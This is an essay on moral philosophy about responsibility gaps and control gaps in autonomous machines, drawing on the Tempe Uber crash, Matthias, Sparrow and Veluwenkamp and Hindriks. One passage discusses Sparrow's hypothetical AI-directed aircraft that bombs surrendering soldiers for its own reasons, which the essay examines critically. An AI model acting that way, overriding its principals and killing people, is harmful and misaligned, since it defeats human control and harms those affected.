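# Control gaps and responsibility gaps: whether autonomous machines can escape human steering

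## Autonomous machines, control and blame

An autonomous machine decides and acts without a human supervising it or intervening at the time. Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons are the standard examples. For about two decades, philosophers have argued over how to morally assess the harm such machines do, and one case is enough to follow most of the argument. A self-driving car is travelling down a city street at night with no one at the wheel or monitoring it remotely. A pedestrian crosses away from any crosswalk, and the car fails to stop and hits her.

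One worry about this case is that the harm seems to warrant blame, but there is nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The other worry is that nobody was in a position to steer the car away from her.

Crashes roughly like this do happen. According to Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026), a driverless Waymo car struck a student near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, though this happened in the morning, at low speed and without injury. A much closer match is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in detail. The Uber car had a person in the driver's seat, so it was not fully autonomous.

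### Operators and enablers

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, classify machines by the role people play in their operation. People operate an ordinary machine throughout. A semi-autonomous machine can decide and act independently only in some situations, and it depends on people for its goals. An example is a drone that finds its own way through certain terrain. An autonomous machine operates without any human oversight or intervention.

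An autonomous machine has enablers but no operators. An operator is a person who takes part directly in what the machine does while it acts. An enabler, such as a designer, software engineer, manufacturer or regulator, makes the machine's action possible without taking part in it.

The Tempe car had both an operator and enablers. It changed lanes, turned and stopped at traffic lights by itself along a mapped route, while the operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that she looked down about six seconds before the crash and did not look up until about one second before it. The enablers were Uber, its engineers and the state of Arizona. The engineers had designed the software. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one, and its test set-up switched off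 the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Arizona had let the testing go ahead without a safety-focused approval process.

The driverless car in the example has no operator in the seat, but it still has all its enablers. Although a passenger in the back takes no part in the driving, she helps make the trip possible by ordering the ride. That makes her an enabler too, though the label fits a little awkwardly.

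Veluwenkamp and Hindriks concede that machines with full autonomy across a wide range of settings are rare, if any exist. But the example requires only a car that nobody is supervising on this trip, whether or not it could drive itself on a mountain road.

### Minimal agents and moral agents

A minimal agent, in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks' sense, has states that are about something, such as beliefs, desires or intentions, and can reason, decide and act on its own. The car is a minimal agent if we don't read too much into the mental words. It keeps a representation of the street, has a destination, and selects a speed and a path to get there. A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them, which is what opens it to blame. For example, that hitting the pedestrian would hurt her is a moral reason to brake, but a minimal agent that brakes doesn't do so because it recognises that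 reason as a moral one.

Philosophers usually class today's machines as minimal agents, though some think a machine could be a moral agent. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives another reason not to blame machines: blame makes sense only if its target can feel something in response, and today's machines cannot. The ability to feel blame is not enough for moral responsibility, since a dog can feel a scolding but nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase. The chapter leaves open whether machines might one day be able to feel something in response to blame.

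Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that a minimal agent is better compared to a young child than to an adult. A young child does things on purpose, sometimes with bad results, but is not yet a full moral agent.

### Causal control and guidance control

Causal control is an agent's actual power to bring about or prevent outcomes. A self-driving car has a good deal of it because its software operates the steering, throttle and brakes.

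This is a minimal kind of control, and having it does little to establish blame. The handbook chapter describes a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of toxin, killing several colleagues. She caused the deaths, but she is not morally responsible for them. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube deliberately, she would be morally responsible, even though the chain of physical events would be almost the same.

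The best-known account of what makes the difference comes from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call it guidance control. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) explains it with an ordinary car. A driver who wants to turn right turns the wheel and guides the car to the right. A driver who sneezes or has a seizure may also make the car go right, but he does not guide it. Now suppose that, unknown to the driver, the steering is broken and the car would have veered right whatever he did. He turns right as he intended, and the fault never comes into play. He lacks regulative control, the power to make things go otherwise, because he could not have made the car go left. But he still guided the car, and Fischer holds that guidance is the only kind of control that moral responsibility requires.

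Fischer and Ravizza give the fullest statement of their theory in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a 1998 book. They start from a first approximation, on which an agent is responsible for an act only if it comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and that responds to reasons. "Mechanism" here means little more than the way the act came about, such as ordinary deliberation, as opposed to hypnosis or a surgeon's electrode.

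Responsiveness to reasons has two parts. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to turn a recognised reason into choice and action. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) illustrates receptivity with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She shows some receptivity if she would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. Recognising one such reason is not enough, because a person who would see $5 million as too much but $6 million as fine has a very strange grasp of reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the reasons an agent would recognise form an understandable pattern. They also require that some of them be moral reasons.

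The requirement for reactivity is deliberately much weaker. The agent needs only one possible situation in which, with the same mechanism at work, it sees a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise because of it. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains that this leaves room for weakness of will, since people often see clearly what they should do, fail to do it, and remain responsible.

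It is less clear that the weak requirement excuses the right people. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses a man with agoraphobia as an example of someone who fails the test. He sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk, accepts that he ought to, and finds it extremely hard to go out. But if he would run out of a burning house, he does react to one reason, which is all the definition literally requires, so he passes the test. Fischer and Ravizza accept the general point because they hold that a mechanism able to react to any one reason can react to all of them. Many critics reject this claim, and Fischer has since written that he could give it up without losing the core of the theory.

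The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own deals with cases such as brainwashing, where a person may respond well to reasons through a process that someone else secretly installed. According to Fischer, people make a mechanism their own by coming to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those effects.

Todd and Tognazzini raise a problem about people that also bears on machines. Their character Tony recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he is incapable of seeing yours that way. His grasp of reasons is good overall, so he seems to pass the test, yet it seems unfair to blame him for slapping you. One repair they consider would require the agent to be able to recognise the reason actually present. With or without that repair, the example shows that a good record across many situations does not establish an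 ability in the situation at hand.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take the two abilities, recognising moral reasons and acting on them, from Fischer and Ravizza's theory and call them "moral control". They choose a neutral label because they do not want their argument to depend on the theory's details.

### How a car can have causal control without moral control

The NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance in the Tempe crash. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which left plenty of time to react, but it classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It assumed that unknown objects were standing still. It also assigned no explicit goal, such as reaching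 the other side, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict that they would cross from their speed, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Braking was a separate problem. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The software capped braking at 0.71 g, although the police estimated that the car could reach 0.92 g on that road. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

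The misclassification resembles a failure of receptivity, and the suppressed braking resembles a failure of reactivity, but only partly, because the car never had either ability. A human driver who sees a woman in the road understands that she could die, whereas the software had labels, predicted paths and a braking rule, all chosen by people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar distinction within human behaviour, saying that when a person acts under a potent drug or a phobia, their mind causally controls what they do, but they lack the rational control that grounds responsibility.

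Better driving would not make the car a moral agent either. Waymo stated that its car in Santa Monica braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it touched the child, and that, by the company's own model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. If those claims are accurate, the car had very good causal control and braked as a conscientious driver would. It imitated moral control well without having any. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp 2023) holds that machines should imitate moral control in this way, and says there is a control gap when a machine's causal control falls short of the moral control it should imitate.

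The car's control over its own conduct differs from people's control over the car. A car could imitate a careful driver almost perfectly even if nobody were able to stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt guidance control to describe people's control, with two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

### The conditions of blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list three conditions for blaming someone who has failed in an obligation. The person must be a moral agent. She must have had causal control, meaning that she performed the action or caused the result. And she must have known, or should have known, that it was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences. Philosophers disagree about exactly what each condition requires but broadly agree that all three are necessary.

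Suppose an engineer at the company that built the driverless car dropped the night-time pedestrian tests to save a week, and the tests would have revealed the fault. She is a moral agent, her decision helped to cause the crash, and she knew what the tests were for. She would not be excused by saying it never occurred to her that the car might meet pedestrians at night. The same point applies to the handbook chapter's example of a driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule. Ignorance does not excuse the driver, because drivers are expected to know it.

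The chapter lists "autonomy" as a condition for blame where Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list moral agency. Autonomy here means the ability to weigh considerations and decide on the basis of them. A car can be autonomous in the sense that it runs without human intervention and still lack this ability, which blame requires.

Even when someone seems to meet the conditions, one of three things may defeat the blame.

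A person has a justification when a weightier obligation overrides the first, so that they do nothing wrong. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks' example, someone breaks a promise to help a friend move house because their own mother needs urgent care. The engineer would have a justification if she had dropped the tests to repair a brake fault that was endangering more people.

An excuse is something about the situation that removes the blame for an act, though the act is still wrong. Dizziness, coercion and ignorance that is not the person's own fault are all excuses. The engineer would be excused if a supplier had given her falsified test results that she could not check.

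An exemption concerns the agent more than the situation. Young children are exempt because they have not yet acquired enough moral control, and psychopathy may exempt an adult. The driverless car is exempt whatever it does because it is a minimal agent.

An excuse does not always remove blame, because people can be at fault for getting into the condition that excuses them. A drunk driver may be unable to react properly at the moment of the crash, but he is indirectly to blame for it because he could have left the car at home when he was sober.

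### Duties before the crash and blame after it

The word "responsible" can refer to a duty as well as to blame. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to do something or see to something. Once the time to act has passed, backward-looking responsibility concerns whether the person met that obligation, and so whether she is a candidate for praise or blame. She is only a candidate because the wrong may be too slight to deserve punishment.

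Many forward-looking duties come with a role. A parent must keep a child safe, and a scientist who works with toxins must check the tubes for cracks. Likewise, an engineer must test how the car handles pedestrians at night. She has this duty before anyone is hurt, and if she skips the test, she has failed in it even if the car never meets a pedestrian in the dark. Conversely, the car may hit someone even though the enablers all did everything they ought to have done.

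The NTSB's recommendations after Tempe concern forward-looking duties of this kind. For example, the agency asked Arizona to require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators before they test automated cars on the state's roads. Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changes, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when the car can no longer avoid the collision.

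## The responsibility gap and the argument that it does not exist

When a self-driving car hits someone, an engineer who skipped its night-time tests is easy to blame. It is harder to assign blame when nobody seems to have been negligent. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn will produce more and more of these harder cases, and his paper gave the problem its name.

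### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To control an action, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives based on those facts.

With ordinary machines, this principle divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. The operating manual describes how the machine behaves in normal use, so the user can predict its behavior and decide what to do with it. The user is responsible for the results as long as the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Likewise, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

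Matthias thinks that sometimes nobody is responsible for a loss. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. There is a sandstorm, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that society bears the cost in this case, and he does not count it as a responsibility gap.

He then changes the example so that the vehicle learns. It films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and picks its route by comparing new terrain with terrain it has already crossed. If it drives into a hole, the technician can say that he gave no such command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars.

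Another of his examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually come close to the shortest overall waiting time, but cannot predict what the elevators will do on a particular afternoon.

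The reason lies in how people build such machines. A person writes every line of a conventional program and can find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. If it keeps learning after installation, earlier tests no longer show how it will behave, and a system that learns by trial and error will make errors. Human supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine may have better information than the supervisor or too much may be happening too fast, as with the controller of 16 elevators in a 90-floor building.

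So makers and users lack the control that responsibility requires, and it would be unjust to blame them. Matthias also thinks that society cannot realistically give up such machines. The result is a growing class of machine actions for which nobody can justly take responsibility, which he calls the responsibility gap.

The argument's weak step is inferring a lack of control from unpredictability. The manufacturer could not have known that this executive would miss this meeting, but it could have known that a system built to shorten the overall wait may leave one person waiting for a very long time, and it could have set a maximum wait. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee that the machine will make no errors, but blame rarely depends on a guarantee. The engineer who skipped the tests didn't know which pedestrian the car would hit, or when, but knowing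 that cars meet pedestrians at night was enough to make her blameworthy.

### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) used a similar worry to argue that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons. In its example, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI correctly identifies that they are surrendering and bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

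Sparrow considers three candidates for a war crimes trial and rejects them all: the people who designed the machine, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself. He argues that the more a machine acts on goals of its own, the less its actions belong to the people who built it or sent it out. Yet it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible. As Oimann and Tollon (2024) summarise his view in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, the machine is too competent for the humans to be responsible for what it does, but not competent enough to bear responsibility itself.

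Sparrow adds the premise that fighting justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths. He argues that an army owes its enemies at least this much respect, that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that courts need someone to prosecute. He accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident in war. He objects to weapons whose nature typically rules out holding anyone responsible, and he puts anti-personnel mines in the same category. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects the increasing speed of battle to end that practice.

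The example assumes a very sophisticated machine. Sparrow even allows that it might have bombed the soldiers to avenge other robots. If a machine understands what surrender is and kills anyway, it is hard to see why it isn't a moral agent. If it only sorts targets by rules, whoever deployed it is at fault for using a weapon that could not be relied on to spare surrendering soldiers. Sparrow thinks that even very advanced machines would fall between these two cases, and his argument works only if some machines do.

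### What counts as a responsibility gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give a definition that is precise enough to test. A responsibility gap exists exactly when two things are true:

1. An artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting.
2. There is no human being whom anyone can blame for it.

"Artificial agent" here covers corporations and other organisations as well as machines.

They contrast this with the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a gap exists when a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A human driver who failed to brake for a woman who had been in plain view for five seconds would be responsible. If the driverless car does the same and none of its enablers is responsible, there is a gap by Himmelreich's definition.

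The first definition requires that blame actually be fitting, whereas Himmelreich's only compares the car with a human driver. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories allow us to assign and the amount that robust intuitions call for. On this definition, there can be a gap even when several people are partly to blame, if their shares seem too small for the harm. There is no gap when a storm destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions, because on reflection nobody thinks that someone must be morally responsible for a storm.

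### The incoherence argument

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the two parts of their definition contradict each other, so that responsibility gaps cannot exist. Slightly reworded, the argument runs:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. There is no human being whom anyone can blame for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
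5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. So (1) and (2) cannot both be true.

Lines 1 and 2 are just the definition. Line 3 follows from the argument's use of the word "fitting", and line 4 is an instance of a more general principle, "reason implies can".

The argument has a small flaw. Line 5 means that it is possible to blame someone, but line 2 only rules out blaming a human. If the car were a moral agent, people could blame it, and lines 1 and 2 would both be true. The argument therefore also needs the premise that nobody can blame the artificial agent itself. This is safe to assume for today's cars but not for corporations, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks usually treat as moral agents.

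**Does "reason implies can" hold for blame?** "Reason implies can" is a principle about actions, on which there is a reason for someone to do something only if she can do it. Ulrike Heuer has objected that people can have reasons to do what they cannot do, as long as they can take efficient steps towards doing it. Streumer (2010), in *Reasons, impossibility and efficient steps*, replied that her examples do not undermine the principle. One of his arguments for it is that nobody has a reason to travel back in time and prevent slavery, however much good it would do, and that the simplest explanation is that nobody can.

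Heuer's exception would do little to support the claim that responsibility gaps exist anyway. The pedestrian's family can press for an investigation, which is a step towards blaming a negligent engineer if there is one. If no engineer was negligent, an investigation cannot bring the family closer to blaming one.

The word "can" causes more trouble, because in one sense anyone can blame the car's engineers, even if they did nothing wrong. Matthias denies that anyone can blame them justly. "Reason implies can" shows only that blaming them is possible, which is compatible with a responsibility gap. One way to repair the argument is to describe the action as blaming someone who deserves it. If nobody deserves blame, then nobody can perform that action, and by Streumer's principle nobody has a reason to.

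Even then, blame is partly a feeling, and people do not choose what they feel. A father with severe depression may have good reason to be happy at his daughter's wedding and still be unable to feel happy. If people can have reasons to feel what they are unable to feel, then line 4 may hold for publicly accusing someone but fail for resenting them.

**Can blame be fitting when there is no fit target?** The father's case differs from a responsibility gap because his happiness would have a proper object. Oimann and Tollon explain that calling an emotion fitting means thinking there is a distinctive kind of reason to feel it toward something. This supports line 3, but it also suggests that a fitting emotion needs a proper object. For example, fear of a bear on the path is fitting only if there is a bear. If blame works the same way, lines 1 and 2 conflict directly, because the car is exempt and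 no human deserves blame, which leaves blame without a proper object. This argument is shorter than the official one and doesn't need "reason implies can".

A defender of the gap could reply that the fitting response is a demand that someone answer for the death, and that a demand can be legitimate even if nobody can meet it. For example, a customer may have a legitimate claim against a company that no longer exists. But that claim arose against somebody, whereas in the supposed gap there was never anyone to direct the demand at.

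The argument therefore succeeds against the definition that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks chose, though the reasoning differs from theirs. It fails against Himmelreich's definition, because one can say without contradiction that nobody is responsible for what the car did and that a human driver would have been. It also fails against the mismatch definition, because an intuition can be robust and still be wrong. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp later called the current concept defective and proposed replacing it with two narrower ones.

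The remaining dispute is over whether to trust the feeling that somebody must be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks offer three explanations for why people feel this way when they shouldn't.

### Harm without blame

Something terrible can happen without anyone being to blame, because those involved may be justified, excused or exempt. People tend to overlook this and assume that someone must be at fault. Suppose the pedestrian runs out from behind a parked van two metres in front of the car, and no brakes could have stopped it in time. The car is exempt and its enablers did nothing wrong, so her death is a tragedy for which nobody is to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the no-blame point.

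Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object to the philosopher David Copp's argument that corporations can be moral agents. Copp describes cases in which a corporation does wrong but every member has an excuse or a justification. Since it seems implausible that nobody is to blame, he concludes that the corporation must itself be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that if the corporation cannot respond to moral reasons, the intuition that someone must be to blame cannot make it a moral agent. They also note that Copp's reasoning, if it worked, would seem to extend to machines, but a car doesn't become able to respond to moral reasons because its engineers are innocent.

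### Blame that reaches the enablers

As the drunk driver shows, a person may be to blame because of an earlier decision. With machines, someone else usually made that decision, so it is easier to miss. A person who sabotages another driver's car can be indirectly to blame for the crash. In a factory example from Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, a mechanical failure injures a worker. The people running the plant that day have an excuse, because it was not their job to put the missing safety measures in place. The safety officers and managers who failed to do so are to blame.

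A driverless car has no operator, so any blame for a crash must be indirect. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp hold that it can fall on the enablers. If the car hit the woman because its software assumed that unidentified objects stand still, as the Uber car's software did in Tempe, the obvious question is who chose that assumption and what they knew.

The same point answers the fear that companies will use machines to escape blame. If executives arrange for a machine to do something wrong so that nobody will be to blame, they are to blame for arranging it.

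An enabler is to blame in this way only if they knew, or should have known, about that kind of danger. Everyone knows that alcohol impairs driving, but it is much less clear what an engineer should have known about a fault that appeared only after millions of miles. When many people are involved, the culprit can also be very hard to identify, but this is a problem of evidence, and someone is still responsible, as in an unsolved murder.

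### Comparing machines with adults

Sparrow supports his claim about the bombed soldiers by noting that a human who did the same thing would immediately face a war crimes charge. Himmelreich includes this kind of comparison in his definition of a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the term "anthropomorphic mistake" for inferring from such a comparison how much blame is fitting when a machine does the harm. They compare the machine to a young child instead, which suggests that a lack of blame need not be a problem, since nobody is troubled when a young child escapes blame.

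A human driver who ignored a woman in plain view would be to blame because the driver is a moral agent. The car is not a moral agent, so the driver's guilt would not show whether anyone is to blame when the car does the same thing.

The comparison with children has limits too. When a toddler fires a gun, people do not blame the toddler, but they do ask who left the gun loaded and within reach. So the comparison removes the blame from the car without showing that nobody is to blame. Thinking about the human driver is not always a mistake either. Before driverless cars, a crash like this usually involved someone who could explain herself, apologise and perhaps go to prison. A bereaved family may reasonably feel they have lost something when there is no such person, even if it doesn't follow that someone else deserves the blame.

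### When the enablers took every reasonable care

Matthias's argument is strongest when no enabler did anything wrong. Suppose the company tested the car at night with thousands of pedestrians, fixed every fault it found and hired outsiders to look for more, and the regulator checked the results. One evening, the car meets a woman carrying a large mirror, a situation no reasonable test would have included. It misreads the reflection as open road and hits her.

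Veluwenkamp and Hindriks consider this an accident for which nobody is to blame. The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas supports a similar conclusion with the example of a soldier who shoots an arrow into a war zone. If she took all reasonable precautions, she is not responsible when the arrow kills someone.

In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne (2025) rejects the analogy because it treats the AI as something that malfunctions, whereas an autonomous machine makes its own decisions and so can do harm while functioning exactly as it should. He argues that a truly autonomous machine's decisions have no causal link to its makers, so even a company with the best intentions would have no influence over them.

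This goes too far, because building and releasing a machine is one of the causes of everything it later does, however surprising. Champagne uses "autonomy" in a very demanding sense, close to free will, and accepts that nobody has yet built a robot that can make its own decisions. The car with the mirror problem learned from data that people selected, in pursuit of goals that people set, so it is closer to the arrow than to a free agent. Champagne also agrees that people can refuse to release such machines, or insist that someone accept responsibility beforehand, which suggests that humans can answer for the decision to release them.

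A better objection, though it doesn't establish a responsibility gap either, is that "accident" sounds too innocent. A company that runs thousands of cars for years can expect some of them to kill people, even if it cannot say whom, so it accepts some rate of deaths by releasing them. If that rate is low enough to justify the release, nobody did wrong. Otherwise, the people who released the cars are to blame and can no longer claim to have taken every reasonable care.

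Matthias comes close to this view in his example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. Its makers designed it to almost never miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. He says the programmer did the best he could, and he adds in a footnote that society accepts the risk because it expects the benefits to be greater. That sounds like a justified risk. If society can accept the loss of a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm without blaming anyone, it is not clear why it must blame someone for a false alarm. The patient may still deserve an explanation and compensation, but that does not show that anyone deserves blame. Some philosophers would call the lack of an explanation a different kind of responsibility gap.

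Sparrow's case is harder to settle this way, because he requires someone to be responsible for deaths in war whether or not anyone did wrong. A commander could meet part of that requirement by answering for the decision to send the weapon. But relatives who want to know why these particular soldiers died would learn only why the army used the machine.

Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon distinguish theories in which who is responsible depends on facts such as control and knowledge from theories in which it depends on our practices of holding one another responsible. They found no author who believes in the gap and holds the second kind of theory. This is unsurprising, because if responsibility depends on our practices, and people come to hold careful manufacturers responsible, then those manufacturers are responsible and there is no gap. But the second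 kind of theory makes it harder to explain how a practice could be unfair, for example if most people started blaming young children.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the worry into a mathematical result. They model groups of people and AI agents acting together, and ask when it is possible to divide responsibility for an outcome among the individual members. They require four things of any legitimate division:

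- **Attributability:** a member gets a share only if it had a causal effect on the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** a member's share cannot be larger than the probability of the outcome given its own action and what it knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** for every type of outcome, at least one member gets a share above some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** for every type of outcome, the shares add up to 1.

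The conflict arises in feedback loops that contain at least one person and one machine. For example, a physician acts on an AI's recommendations, and the physician's updates feed back into the AI. For each machine in the loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga rate from 0 to 1 how far its actions fall outside what its human supervisor would approve and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's, then multiply the two numbers. The lowest product in the loop is *a*.

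Their key lemma is that when only the members of the loop affect an outcome, no member, human or machine, can foresee it with a probability above 1 − *a*. The foreseeability condition then limits each member's share of responsibility to 1 − *a*, so the shares in a loop of *n* members add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible when *a* is above the "accountability horizon" of 1 − 1/*n*. For three members, this threshold is about 0.667. If *a* is 0.7, each of the three can take at most 0.3, so the total is at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility is left over.

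| Example | Members of smallest loop | *a* | Threshold | Most that the shares can add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital decision support | 3 | 0.175 | 0.667 | 2.475 |
| Financial trading | 3 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 1.137 |
| Trading with more autonomous agents | 3 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.900 |
| AI assistance for elected officials | no loop | n/a | n/a | no limit from the theorem |

Only the trading system with increased autonomy crosses the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga also checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups. They point out that this tests the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

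The lemma itself is doubtful. Its proof limits how much a member's information reveals about the outcome, and then wrongly treats this as a limit on how probable the outcome can be for that member. A person who knows nothing about today's weather can still be 95% sure that it won't rain in a desert.

Even if the lemma holds, the theorem does little to support Matthias's worry, because completeness requires people to assign a full measure of responsibility for every outcome, even a pure accident, which is what the no-blame point disputes. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness partly by citing a principle of Roman law that every actionable harm has a defendant, but whether the careful company's crash is that kind of harm is the point in dispute. They also consider letting the shares add up to a smaller fraction, which raises the threshold. The conflict with completeness disappears entirely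 only if the total may be zero, which is the right total for a blameless accident.

The foreseeability condition is also much stricter than the standard people ordinarily use to assign blame. If one drunken trip in a thousand ends in a crash, a drunk driver could foresee a crash with a probability of only 0.001 before setting off. The condition would therefore limit him to a thousandth of the responsibility if he crashed, while most people would give him nearly all of it.

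The proof gives no share of responsibility at all to enablers or anyone else outside the loop, on the ground that changing an outsider's action does not change the equations describing how the loop's members behave. But designers write those equations, so the model leaves out the people Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would blame first.

Finally, the theorem allows machines to bear shares of responsibility, although Matthias was asking about humans. The loop in the hospital example contains one physician and two machines. By the lemma, the physician can bear at most 0.825 of the responsibility for an outcome that only the loop affects, so the machines must bear at least 0.175, even though the example is supposed to be unproblematic. If machines cannot bear responsibility, then a loop with only one human in it violates the four conditions whenever *a* is above zero. Even if *a* is 0.01, so that the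 machine almost never departs from what its supervisor would approve, a hundredth of the responsibility could not be assigned to anyone.

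## What a control gap is

Suppose a self-driving car cannot recognise pedestrians in the dark but has so far driven only by day. It has hurt nobody, so there is no crash to blame anyone for, but it should not be on the road. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) introduced the term "control gap" for this kind of shortfall, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) developed the idea for organisations as well as machines. They consider the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent, so they think philosophers should worry about control gaps instead.

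### The definition

An agent has a control gap exactly when its actual causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have or imitate.

Any agent can have a control gap, including a drunk driver or a company. A toaster with bad wiring cannot, because it doesn't decide anything. Moral agents ought to have moral control. Because minimal agents cannot have it, the most anyone can ask of them is to imitate it by acting as if they responded to moral reasons.

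How much moral control an agent ought to have or imitate depends on where it works and what it can do to others. A robot lawnmower should stop for a child's foot, but it doesn't need to weigh conflicting promises. A chess program that plays against itself on an isolated computer affects nobody, so it doesn't need to imitate moral control at all.

The comparison in the definition is puzzling because causal control and moral control are different kinds of thing. A car with stronger brakes has more causal control, but it is no better at recognising reasons to brake. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a drunk driver had less moral control than he should have had, which compares two amounts of moral control. They cannot say the same about a car, because it has no moral control.

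It makes more sense to compare how the car behaves with how a person with enough moral control would behave in the situations the car is likely to meet where it will drive. The car has a control gap if it does worse than that person too often, or when the harm would be serious. This also explains how a car with good brakes can have a control gap. The Uber car in Tempe could have braked harder than its software allowed, so the problem was how the software used the causal control it had.

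### How a machine imitates moral control

Moral control involves both recognising moral reasons and acting on them, and a machine has to imitate both. For example, a robot that delivers medicine in a hospital might meet a patient on crutches in a narrow corridor. It must imitate recognition by detecting the patient and treating her differently from a trolley, and imitate action by waiting for her to pass even if that makes the delivery late. The robot does not understand why a fall would be bad for her, but its engineers do, and they build it to behave accordingly.

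One good performance does not show that the robot has learned to respond to the right reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require the reasons an agent recognises to form an understandable pattern, and a similar requirement makes sense for imitation. If the robot waits for patients in blue gowns but not for patients in green ones, it has learned to respond to a colour, and nobody may notice until the hospital changes its gowns.

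A machine can imitate moral control without copying human weaknesses. The robot never gets tired or impatient, so it may wait for patients more reliably than a porter would.

### The drunk driver and the sober driver

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use two drivers, one of them drunk, to explain how much control an agent needs. Alcohol has made the drunk driver worse at recognising moral reasons and at acting on them in time. He has a control gap when he gets into the car, whether or not he later hits anyone.

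Veluwenkamp and Hindriks focus on the risk that a drunk driver and a badly designed machine both create. They are wary of holding machines to the standard of a normal, sober human because this might be another case of the anthropomorphic mistake. The drunk driver exposes other people to a danger so great that it is morally unacceptable.

The sober driver also has an accident, but not because she was negligent or reckless. Perhaps the sun was in her eyes. She is not to blame, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that the risk she imposed was acceptable, no matter how terrible the result.

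*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* has a similar example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. Once the wheel is off, she has almost no causal control over the car, so taken literally, the definition would give her a control gap at that moment. But she has not imposed an unacceptable risk on anyone. The definition works better if it covers the whole activity, including the care she took beforehand.

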